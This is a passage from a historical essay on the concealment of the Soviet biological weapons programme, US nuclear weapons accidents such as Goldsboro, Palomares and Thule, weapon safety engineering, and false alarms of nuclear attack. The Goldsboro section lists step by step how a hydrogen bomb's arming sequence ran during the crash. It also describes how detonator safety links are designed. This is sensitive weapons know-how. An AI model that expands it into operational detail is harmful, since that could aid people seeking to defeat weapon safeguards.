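Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in late October 1989, although Zilinskas gives the date as March. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he described a programme ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated.

Soviet leaders now had to decide how much to admit. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published papers that Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, had collected. A December 1989 memo records a decision to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry cautiously proposed exchanging some information with the West and saying that the matter was under investigation. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict every earlier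 Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the proposal, blaming it on "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow protested that the Soviet Union had a large secret biological weapons programme. The notes of the Soviet official who received the protest support this date, though Leitenberg gives mid-March. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a letter that gave a selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes from the letter that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to foreigners.

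Later that week US Secretary of State James Baker raised the subject with Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze during a car journey and handed him a paper setting out what American officials knew. Shevardnadze replied that "he didn't think it could be so" but would check. In July officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft a fuller answer, which Shevardnadze gave Baker on 1 August: "We have no biological weapons."

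By then the leadership had begun to get rid of the most incriminating evidence. From November 1986 onward, the Politburo discussed proposals to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme, though Leitenberg thinks destruction did not begin until late 1989. British and American experts made their first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

How much Gorbachev knew is less clear. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders, who pressed him or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Hoffman says only that Gorbachev's role before the Zaikov letter is unclear and that the letter gave him some details. Either way, the officials he depended on for information habitually lied to him.

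### How far Alibek can be trusted

Ken Alibek, who had been first deputy chief of Biopreparat since 1988, left for the United States in 1992. His position allowed him to give a fuller account than Pasechnik. He became the programme's best-known witness, but he described some things he had only heard about as well as his own work.

The best check on Alibek's account is the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who spent about ten years on it and interviewed about a dozen former weapons scientists and dozens of other people. They broadly agree with him on the number of sites and the existence of large reserve plants, but they reject his claim that the Soviet Union had prepared SS-18 intercontinental missiles to carry germs. They write that the bomblet system for the missile was never finished or tested.

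The error fits Alibek's position. He knew Biopreparat's laboratories and plants well, but the military was responsible for delivering the weapons, and the programme's compartments kept much of that work from him. His testimony is therefore stronger on Biopreparat than on missiles or war plans. The two historians' check also has limits, because they relied heavily on former staff, who could have shared his mistakes. Russia's archives on the subject are closed, and Russian law makes it a crime to reveal information about the old programme.

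### Why the inspections failed and what aid achieved

Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in early 1992 and promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers who had run it. The officers kept their posts and, according to Leitenberg, had advised him to continue the work. Scientific American reports that the military hid what remained of the programme from civilian leaders.

After more scientists defected, Britain and the United States said in September 1992 that Russia was still working on biological weapons. They pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement, which promised access to its military biological sites. The three governments never agreed on terms for the visits, and Russian negotiators dragged out the talks from 1993 until they ended in 1996. Leitenberg blames the negotiators and Yeltsin, who lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. Britain and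 the United States could not demand inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention either.

Foreigners gained more access when American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites to civilian work, and it was enough to confirm the conversion. Sites that needed the money had a reason to admit visitors, but the military laboratories could manage without it.

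Aid projects in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, under agreements with the United States, also neutralized many tons of weapons material containing anthrax spores. Rambler reports that Soviet officials had hurriedly buried hundreds of tons of spores on Vozrozhdeniye Island in 1988, which conflicts with the date Leitenberg gives for the start of destruction. By 2001 the shrinking Aral Sea had joined the island to the mainland, so animals or people could in theory have reached the burial pits. American specialists treated the pits with a chlorine compound in 2001 and 2002, but nobody independently checked the result.

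More than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left after 1991, many of them for Western laboratories. Leitenberg concludes that, as far as anyone can tell, virtually no weapons expertise or material spread to other countries. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration has since dismissed staff and cancelled programmes central to preventing the development and use of biological weapons.

### What is known of Russia's programme now

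In April 2025, the U.S. State Department repeated its charge that Russia is still violating the convention, in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). According to The Washington Times (2025), the report describes an offensive programme that "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. The Arms Control Association describes a similar charge in 2005, which cited Russia's reluctance to provide information and the influential jobs that former weapons officials still held. These details are reasons for suspicion but don't prove that Russia has weapons, and any stronger evidence is presumably classified.

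Journalists have found new construction at several sites. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, summarized in haqqin.az's *Россия будет испытывать биологическое оружие*, identified ten new buildings at Sergiev Posad-6, a military site near Moscow where Soviet scientists had worked on viral weapons. Some of the buildings have features of high-containment laboratories. The site's director says it develops protection against biological attack. Satellite images cannot disprove this, because a laboratory developing an Ebola vaccine can look like one turning the virus into a weapon.

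The Dossier Center obtained documents about the old Sverdlovsk compound and counted at least 102 researchers there. It reports that staff work on antibiotic-resistant anthrax and test how animals respond to inhaled peptides, small molecules that regulate the body. A biologist who reviewed the documents said nobody gives peptide medicines as an aerosol. Leitenberg cautioned that a substance that has an effect in a laboratory is not a weapon unless there is a way to deliver it.

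Libertatea's *Insula secretă din Rusia unde ar putea fi ascunse secrete despre arme* reports that in 2026 Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty investigated a new laboratory on Lisy Island, north-west of Moscow. The laboratory belongs to a civilian medical agency, but its head came from the military's main biological research institute. Leitenberg thinks military work may be expanding under civilian cover, which is also how Biopreparat operated.

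Russia says its research is purely defensive. Its officials also deny that the Soviet programme was offensive and accuse the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukraine. In June 2026 Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev said that newly published documents supported this accusation, according to *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. He pointed to germs that did not match Ukraine's current health problems, but a country may study them for many other reasons. Leitenberg said of similar Russian claims in 2015 that the laboratories were former Soviet sites that Western countries had helped convert to civilian disease research.

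The same secrecy surrounds possible accidents. In October 2026 Russian officials said that a worker at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute had died of pneumonia of unknown cause. They reported no laboratory accident and no germs connected with her work. But at an event described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Reading Russia's Silence*, the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz said that the authorities isolated nearly 200 of her contacts and had early online mentions of plague removed. He asked why ordinary pneumonia would call for such a response. There is no public evidence that she had plague.

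## Accidents with US nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons have burned on runways, sunk in the sea and broken apart on farmland, but none has accidentally produced even a partial nuclear explosion. Outsiders can study these accidents in far more detail than Soviet ones because the Pentagon published a list of them around 1980, and researchers have since obtained internal reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The reports describe how close a hydrogen bomb came to exploding in North Carolina in 1961, and how long engineers argued with the Pentagon over making such weapons safer.

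### From removable cores to sealed pits

In most nuclear weapons, a layer of conventional explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium. Detonators all over the explosive must fire at the same instant so that the shock wave squeezes the core evenly and starts the nuclear explosion. If a fire or a blow sets off the explosive at a single point, the uneven blast should tear the weapon apart and scatter its radioactive material. Reese calls this a built-in safety feature in *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a text for a military medical course. However, Wellerstein (2013) writes in *The final switch* that some American designs could have produced a nuclear yield from a detonation at a single point.

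Until the late 1950s, crews kept the nuclear core in a separate capsule, so a crash could at worst set off the conventional explosive. In the sealed-pit weapons that followed, the core sat permanently inside the explosive. These weapons suited the Strategic Air Command, which wanted some of its bombers fully armed at all times. But their safety depended on keeping electric current away from the detonators.

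Military leaders played down the risk of an accidental detonation. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate first, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), warned that if a crash set off the conventional explosive in a sealed-pit weapon, the blast would scatter plutonium and people might have to leave the area.

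The weapons laboratories were less confident. Sandia, in New Mexico, designs the electrical and mechanical parts of American nuclear weapons. In 1959 its physicist Carl Carlson put the risk of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million, not counting human error. He thought that absolute safety was impossible while the weapons had to be ready for use, and that safety was "a matter of playing percentages". He also asked the Pentagon to set up a channel for reporting every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission.

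### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber on airborne alert lost its right wing and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew members died. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, fell out of the aircraft.

The parachute of one bomb opened, and the bomb landed almost intact. Wellerstein quotes a 1987 Sandia review that reconstructs what happened inside it:

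1. The bomb bay twisted as the aircraft broke up, which pulled out a safety pin. The crew were supposed to pull this pin from the cockpit with a cord.
2. The bomb fell free and a cable came out of it, which let a generator supply power.
3. Pressure switches closed, the parachute opened and a timer ran.
4. The low-voltage and high-voltage batteries came on.
5. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

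The signal did not reach the detonators because the arm/safe switch was still at "safe". Moving the switch took a 28-volt signal, which a crew member would normally send from the cockpit.

The other bomb fell without a parachute and broke apart. Its timer never started the high-voltage battery, so it was further from exploding. But when investigators recovered its arm/safe switch, the indicator pointed to "armed". Sandia concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and also damaged the contacts that the bomb needed to fire. The National Security Archive at first considered this bomb the closer call, but corrected itself after hearing from the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote a history of nuclear weapons accidents.

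Sources also disagree about whether the second bomb's conventional explosive went off. The 1987 review says it did, while the official summary that Reese reprints says there was no explosion. The official summary seems more likely to be right, since the switch survived well enough for Sandia to examine its contacts. The Air Force dug down 50 feet but never recovered one part of the bomb, which contained uranium. It bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there.

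The claim that a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion comes from Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, who wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), Jones counted four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air, and the breakup of the aircraft defeated two others. Jones was writing to correct a popular account of the accident, not to cause alarm. That account had exaggerated the size of the bombs, among other mistakes.

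Other accounts describe the devices differently. The blog Unredacted repeats a report that five of six mechanisms failed. Hansen, in *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, agrees with Jones that three of four operated, but lists other parts that stayed idle, including the unit that stores the electric charge for the detonators. Those parts may have been idle only because the arm/safe switch had cut them off, so they are not clear evidence that the bomb had more than one barrier left. Hansen also says the bombs had no nuclear capsule, which would have made a nuclear explosion impossible, but the National Security Archive counts them among the sealed-pit weapons, which had no separate capsule to leave out.

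In an internal Sandia film, engineers present both sides of the argument, that the bomb worked as designed and that all but one of its switches operated. The film also mentions about thirty incidents in which the same kind of switch operated unintentionally. A short circuit in a disintegrating bomber could have supplied the 28 volts. Jones's claim therefore holds up well for the first bomb.

The Joint Chiefs' 1958 reassurance is less convincing, because four control mechanisms offer strong protection only if they fail independently. At Goldsboro, a single accident triggered most of them in sequence, because the pressure switches, timer and batteries responded to the fall just as they would have if the crew had meant to drop the bomb.

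Senior officials knew how serious the accident had been. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a closed meeting in January 1963 that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. Residents knew about the crash and the bombs, but Jones's assessment stayed classified until Schlosser obtained it in 2013, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The main immediate change was modest, with Sandia's analysts urging the Air Force to speed up a modification, already under way, that removed the cords from similar bombs on airborne alert.

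### Palomares, 1966

On 17 January 1966 another B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refuelling tanker over the coast of southern Spain. Seven of the eleven crew members died, and four hydrogen bombs fell near the village of Palomares. The conventional explosive in two of them went off and scattered plutonium, as Strauss had warned. The National Security Archive says this happened in three of the bombs, but Reese accounts for all four: two exploded, and searchers found one on land and recovered the last from the sea on 7 April.

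American and Spanish officials knew the bomber had been carrying nuclear weapons, but American policy was to neither confirm nor deny their presence abroad, and the Spanish government asked the Americans to avoid discussing the nuclear aspect. When reporters kept asking, Air Force press officers referred to "the thing that is not a bomb". In early March, about six weeks after the crash, the US government publicly acknowledged that a bomb was missing.

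Spain banned flights over its territory by aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, but airborne alert continued on other routes. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation home, but some plutonium stayed in the ground. In 2015 the two governments were still negotiating a further clean-up.

### Thule, 1968

The Strategic Air Command kept a bomber flying at all hours over Thule, an American air base in Greenland with a radar station for detecting Soviet missiles. If the station stopped transmitting, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack was the cause. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard one of these bombers, and it crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. Six of the seven crew members survived. All four of the aircraft's hydrogen bombs broke up and scattered radioactive debris over the ice.

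The Pentagon soon acknowledged the accident, but the crash embarrassed the Danish government because Greenland was Danish territory and Denmark had publicly refused since 1957 to have nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime. But in November 1957, the American ambassador had asked Prime Minister H. C. Hansen whether he wanted to know if the United States stored such weapons in Greenland. Hansen replied in a secret note that he had no comment. The United States took this as permission and kept nuclear weapons at Thule from 1958 to 1965.

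After the crash, Danish leaders said that the ban covered Greenland and did not mention Hansen's note. The government released the note only in 1995, 38 years after he wrote it. That year it also agreed to pay 50,000 kroner each to about 1,700 workers who had been at Thule during the clean-up. It is unclear which of Hansen's successors knew what he had written. The Danish government's silence about the note was closer to a cover-up than the American refusal to discuss where weapons were, because Danish leaders told voters the opposite of what their prime minister had tacitly accepted.

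Crews removed some 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and wreckage over four months. They never found a uranium rod from the second stage of one of the bombs. The BBC later suggested that an entire bomb might be missing. The Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen argues that only the rod was lost, and the National Security Archive finds his account more convincing. American censors still withhold a statement that a US official made to a Danish diplomat a few days after the crash.

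The United States ended airborne alert in 1968. Reese gives the accidents at Palomares and Thule as one reason, along with the rising cost of the flights and the arrival of missiles that could survive a first strike.

### The standards of 1968 and the engineering behind them

The two accidents also led officials to decide how much risk of an accidental detonation they would accept. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the chairman of the Pentagon committee that dealt with the AEC, sent the commission numerical standards for new weapons. The standards, which still apply, limit the chance of an accidental detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in each accident.

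The National Security Archive summarizes the standard as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. This matches a limit of one in a billion per weapon lifetime if each weapon lasts ten years, because ten thousand weapons would then have a combined risk of about one in a million per year. It also matches a limit of one in a million per accident if there is one accident a year. More accidents would raise the total risk even if every weapon met the standard.

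The standard was hard to meet because an accident can send current to the detonators in many ways. A crash can crush a live wire against one that leads to the firing system. Fire chars the plastic insulation around wires and circuits, and charred plastic can conduct electricity. Lightning and static discharge can also bring in current from outside.

It was even harder to prove that a weapon met the standard. William Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) that military contractors claimed some failures had probabilities with ten or more zeros after the decimal point. Nobody had accident data that could support such figures. Stevens's staff tested the method behind them on the wiring diagram of an imaginary electric stove, with switches much like those of an early weapon. Their computer found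 so many ways for the stove to fail that checking them all was impractical.

Stevens therefore asked his engineers for a design whose behaviour they could predict. He wanted them to put the hardware on a table, say what it would do in a fire and invite sceptics to prove them wrong. They combined strong links and weak links to protect the exclusion region, a sealed area around the firing system. Engineers place the two kinds of link close together so that both are exposed to the same heat or shock, and the weak links fail before the strong ones.

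At Goldsboro, a strong link would not have responded to a stray 28-volt current, because it needs a particular pattern of pulses. The approach also replaces an impossible calculation with a smaller number of tests, in which engineers heat or crush the links and see which fail first. They must still use judgment to choose which accidents to test for.

Insensitive explosives do not explode on impact or in a fire, so they make an accident much less likely to scatter plutonium, the danger that Strauss had raised. But they made bombs larger. From 1968 to 1970, Sandia studied a "super-safe" bomb and found that protecting its conventional explosive from accidental detonation would add several inches to its diameter and make it heavier. Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not want such a bomb, but the study did produce an early version of the coded switch.

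### Sandia's argument with the Pentagon

The new designs did not make the thousands of older weapons already on alert any safer. Robert Peurifoy, who led weapon development at Sandia in the 1970s, wanted the military to withdraw the least safe of these or refit them with modern safety devices. In 1974 he persuaded Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, to write to the government that seven types of bombs and missiles carried by aircraft needed to be withdrawn or refitted.

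Stevens recalled that officials at the Pentagon and the AEC answered mostly with "delaying actions" (National Security Archive, 2022). Sandia's staff tried to persuade them with a display board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing. Some defence officials saw the presentation as an attack on their management of the stockpile, and Stevens wrote that they became so angry that their comments "defied reason".

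A formal review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could predict at what point an accident might set off any of the weapons. Rather than replace the whole stockpile, senior officials decided to do more studies and improve it gradually, because no accidental detonation had happened. Sandia objected to this reasoning and identified four weapons that needed urgent attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but Sandia was still concerned about the same four weapons in the late 1980s.

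The services had practical reasons to resist. Refitting old weapons used money that could have gone to new ones, and it took weapons off alert during the work. In 1959 General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, had written of finding "a point of balance" between safety and a quick, reliable weapon. Officers also disliked any suggestion that their crews made mistakes. One safety device would keep a weapon from arming until it sensed conditions such as the acceleration of a launch. When Sandia's engineers nicknamed the device a "goofproofer", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

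The division between civilian designers and military users could also work well. Richard Shay, an AEC official, decided that the Navy's plan to fix a fault in its Polaris A-3 missile was inadequate. A knowledgeable crew member could have tampered with metal shields around the circuits and launched the missile without permission. The Pentagon's own atomic energy adviser agreed with Shay, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. Shay received a pay rise for his work.

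A dispute over the W69 warhead lasted until the end of the Cold War. The W69 armed the Short-Range Attack Missile, which bombers carried while parked on alert. In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with these missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind kept the flames away from the weapons. In the late 1980s, senior officials were still avoiding questions about the warhead's safety. Laboratory directors then testified to Congress about the problem, and the Washington Post reported on it. In 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned the missile from bombers on peacetime alert.

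Sandia had an interest in favouring new hardware because designing it was the laboratory's business, and much of this account comes from Stevens, who took one side in the dispute. But the Pentagon accepted Sandia's main recommendations and Cheney took the missile off alert, which supports Stevens.

### Damascus, 1980

On 18 September 1980, three days after the Grand Forks fire, Air Force technicians were working on a Titan II missile in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas. According to a newspaper caption reproduced in Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), they had forgotten the right tool and used an unauthorized wrench. One of them dropped its heavy socket, which fell down the silo and pierced a fuel tank. Early the next morning the missile exploded. The blast killed one airman, injured 21 other people and threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not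 detonate. It was the missile version of the B53, one of the four weapons that Sandia had marked as urgent the previous decade.

The Air Force knew within minutes that fuel was leaking, and nearby residents left their homes that night. The public learned of the explosion at once, but the Air Force at first would not say, even to Arkansas officials, whether the missile had carried a warhead. The people responsible for local safety had to guess what hazards they might face.

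The Damascus accident led the Pentagon to prepare its list of 32 accidents, according to Unredacted, and the list made some of them public for the first time. The Pentagon had released some information in 1977, so the Damascus accident sped up disclosure that had already begun. The Reagan administration decided in 1981 to retire the Titan II, and the last one left service in 1987.

### Whether 32 is the right number

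The official list covers accidents from 1950 to 1980 and has had no additions since. A member of the government's nuclear emergency team has insisted that there were exactly 32 accidents. In his interview with Drollette, Schlosser calls the number "completely arbitrary".

One of his two main objections is that the list includes accidents that posed no danger of a nuclear explosion. He counts sixteen of these, and the summaries in Reese give the same total. In those cases, the core was missing or stored separately, or the weapon was in pieces. In one, the cargo was two nuclear cores with no bombs.

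The other objection is that the list leaves out accidents with complete weapons. In January 1961, shortly before Goldsboro, an American fighter at the Lakenheath air base in England dropped its fuel tanks when the pilot started the engine. The fuel caught fire and engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft, but firefighters put out the flames before the bomb's explosive went off. Schlosser says the American and British governments denied the accident. He also found a record from 1960 of a Navy aircrew unloading a bomb whose firing unit was fully charged. The list also omits the Grand Forks fire.

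Schlosser obtained a 225-page Pentagon document that describes about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967. He says that many were trivial and some were very serious. This figure cannot be added to the earlier finding that at least 1,200 weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, because that finding counts weapons rather than incidents and covers different years. For example, a crash with four bombs aboard would be counted as one accident but four weapons.

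The Pentagon's 32 is therefore best read as a list of events that met its definition of a serious accident, with some omissions. Both that total and the figure of 1,000, which mixes dangerous events with routine mistakes, are poor guides to how often a detonation was possible. Lists that claim to follow the official one can also mislead. For example, Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows* gives the American total of 32 but includes accidents on Soviet submarines.

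The official descriptions can also understate the harm. In 1958 a bomber accidentally dropped a bomb without its nuclear core on Mars Bluff, South Carolina. The Pentagon's summary mentions property damage and several injuries. According to Unredacted, the bomb's conventional explosive destroyed a family's house and damaged five other homes and a church.

Secrecy within the government probably did more damage than the public count, because it kept a large part of the evidence from the engineers whose job was to prevent accidents. Peurifoy and Stevens had never seen the 225-page document until Schlosser showed it to them decades later, and they had not heard of many of the events in it. Carlson had asked in 1959 for this kind of information to reach the AEC.

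In 1964, Sandia learned of an accident in time for its specialists to help. Two airmen checking the security system of a missile silo in South Dakota removed and reinserted a fuse several times, which fired a small rocket and knocked a warhead 75 feet to the floor. The Air Force asked for help but was ready to move the warhead before experts arrived. A laboratory official advised it to wait, and the experts made sure that static electricity from the crane could not reach the weapon. Sandia's report recommended that the laboratories send people to future accidents whether or not the military asked.

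### Minot, Y-12 and oversight since the Cold War

Newer weapons are much safer, and the US removed many opportunities for accidents when it took its bombers off alert in 1991. The best-known failures since then have been in guarding and accounting for weapons and their materials.

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded cruise missiles onto a B-52 without noticing that six of them carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that such weapons require and then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The warheads had been missing unnoticed for about 36 hours when staff there discovered them, hours after the bomber landed.

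The warheads had modern safety devices and explosives that resist shock and heat, so an accidental nuclear explosion was very unlikely. But several people had skipped checks that should have caught the mistake, and the warheads would have been easier to steal than usual. Military Times reported the error about a week later, after people in the Air Force told its reporters. In 2008, after officials discovered that the Air Force had also mistakenly sent missile parts to Taiwan, the defence secretary removed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general. The Air Force created a single command for its bombers and nuclear missiles the following year.

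The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores much of the country's weapons-grade uranium. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the outer wall of the uranium storage building. They painted slogans on it and waited for a guard. Some of the cameras were broken, and guards had grown used to false alarms. The break-in shows that several layers of security had failed together, but not that a thief could have taken any uranium, because the activists had no means of getting inside. The public learned of the break-in almost immediately because the activists wanted publicity.

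One private company ran the plant for the government, and another supplied the guards. Investigators found that staff had left faulty equipment unrepaired and that federal officials had relied too much on the contractors' assurances. The government dismissed the security company and replaced several managers. State custody of the material therefore depended on private companies and on how closely a small federal staff supervised them.

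That staff belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons complex. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 300 of its employees, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. The main outside check on safety is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a five-seat body that Congress created in 1988. It can inspect the plants and publish recommendations, but it cannot order the Department of Energy to follow them. During 2025, departures left it with fewer than the three members it needs for a quorum.

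## False alarms of nuclear attack and accidental missile launches

Switches inside a warhead can prevent an accidental explosion, but not a launch by a government that wrongly believes an attack has begun. During the Cold War both superpowers expected to have only minutes to decide whether to launch their missiles before incoming ones destroyed them. Declassified documents describe the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 in detail, while accounts of the Soviet and Russian ones rely mostly on people's memories.

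### How the United States checked a warning

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe how the system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile, so a real attack should have appeared on both. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could have taken much less.

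Officers at four command posts held conference calls to compare what they saw. The posts included those of the Strategic Air Command and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. Duty officers evaluated a signal in a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and began moves to protect bombers and command aircraft. A missile attack conference would also have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats and four threat assessment conferences.

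They held one of those four on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the West Coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine's missile. At four in the morning the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer should technically have called Brzezinski and the defense secretary as well. Officers considered calling them but did not do so at once. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

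### Test data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Staff had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation reached the live display. NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, and nobody managed to reproduce it. The usual story is that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

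Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm of November 9, 1979, to President Carter in a secret report, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw that the satellites and radars were detecting nothing, and they judged the warning false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to issue its assessment. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

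Popular accounts describe a larger military response. The Arms Control Association writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no American nuclear force had gone on higher alert. He had a reason to play the episode down, but he was writing secretly to a president who could check his account with the commanders.

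The Pentagon acknowledged the alarm a day later. Officials told reporters that it had been too minor to bring to top leaders' attention, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). This explanation alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who complained to Carter on 14 November that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried that nobody had told the president. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Washington replied that the Soviet message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

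NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of money. After the alarm the Air Force built a separate test centre, which began work in September 1980. In the meantime Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. But according to a declassified memo published by the National Security Archive, test data again went out as real on 6 March, apparently in 1980, because of an operator's mistake. The test team caught it, and the alert went no further than a display conference.

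### The faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD's screens showed no attack. The command's screen cleared and then showed missiles again, and twelve minutes after the first warning the Pentagon's screen also showed 200. The duty officer there called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew the warning was false. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first warning. By then the Pacific Command's airborne command post had taken off, although NORAD had confirmed beforehand that there was no threat.

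A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was changing some zeros to twos at random. NORAD had no display of the messages it sent, so its staff could not see the error.

A six-second alarm on 28 May had given some warning of the problem. One screen showed 2,020 missiles and another showed about 9,000. The public did not learn of this alarm until the National Security Archive published documents in 2012. Engineers installed a software fix after 3 June, but on 6 June it failed to catch a repeat of the error, and some bomber crews started their engines again during a 17-minute alert.

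Brown called the situation "very serious" in a memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). He feared that officers who had seen repeated false alarms might ignore a real one. He also wanted to make the repairs "with a minimum of publicity", though the Washington Post had reported the 3 June alarm within three days.

The telephone calls warning Brzezinski of a Soviet attack may also have come that night. In Robert Gates's memoir, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls back to say 2,200. Brzezinski is one minute from telephoning Carter when Odom calls again to say that it is a false alarm. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm reached the Pentagon at about 2:40 a.m. Washington time and one screen showed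 2,020 missiles. According to UPI (2019), analysts in Colorado saw the apparent November attack at 3 a.m., which would have been 5 a.m. in Washington. Gates blames exercise tapes, which points to November, but he may have combined details of the two alarms.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had checked the data at every step. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, later said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because starting bomber engines falls far short of an attack, but in a crisis the Soviet Union might have seen it as preparation for one.

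NORAD changed the test message so it no longer looked like a warning, and it added a display of everything it sent. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting crews. These repairs and the changes to testing cost more than $16 million. But that July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again.

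Officials disagreed about who should investigate. Odom argued in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the Joint Chiefs and the Strategic Air Command "cannot be left to review the problems alone". Hart and Goldwater found that four Air Force commands managed parts of the warning system, and that the Air Force had to buy the system's computers under the same rules that applied to payroll computers.

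### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

Tension was much higher in 1983. From 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was to detect Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its head, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018). By autumn 1983 some senior Soviet officials feared that NATO would attack under cover of an exercise.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Within minutes he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that a real attack would not begin with five missiles and that he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars had not detected any missiles, though they could have done so only later in the flight. He recalled that he was not sure he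 was right until no missiles arrived. Investigators found that the satellite system had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

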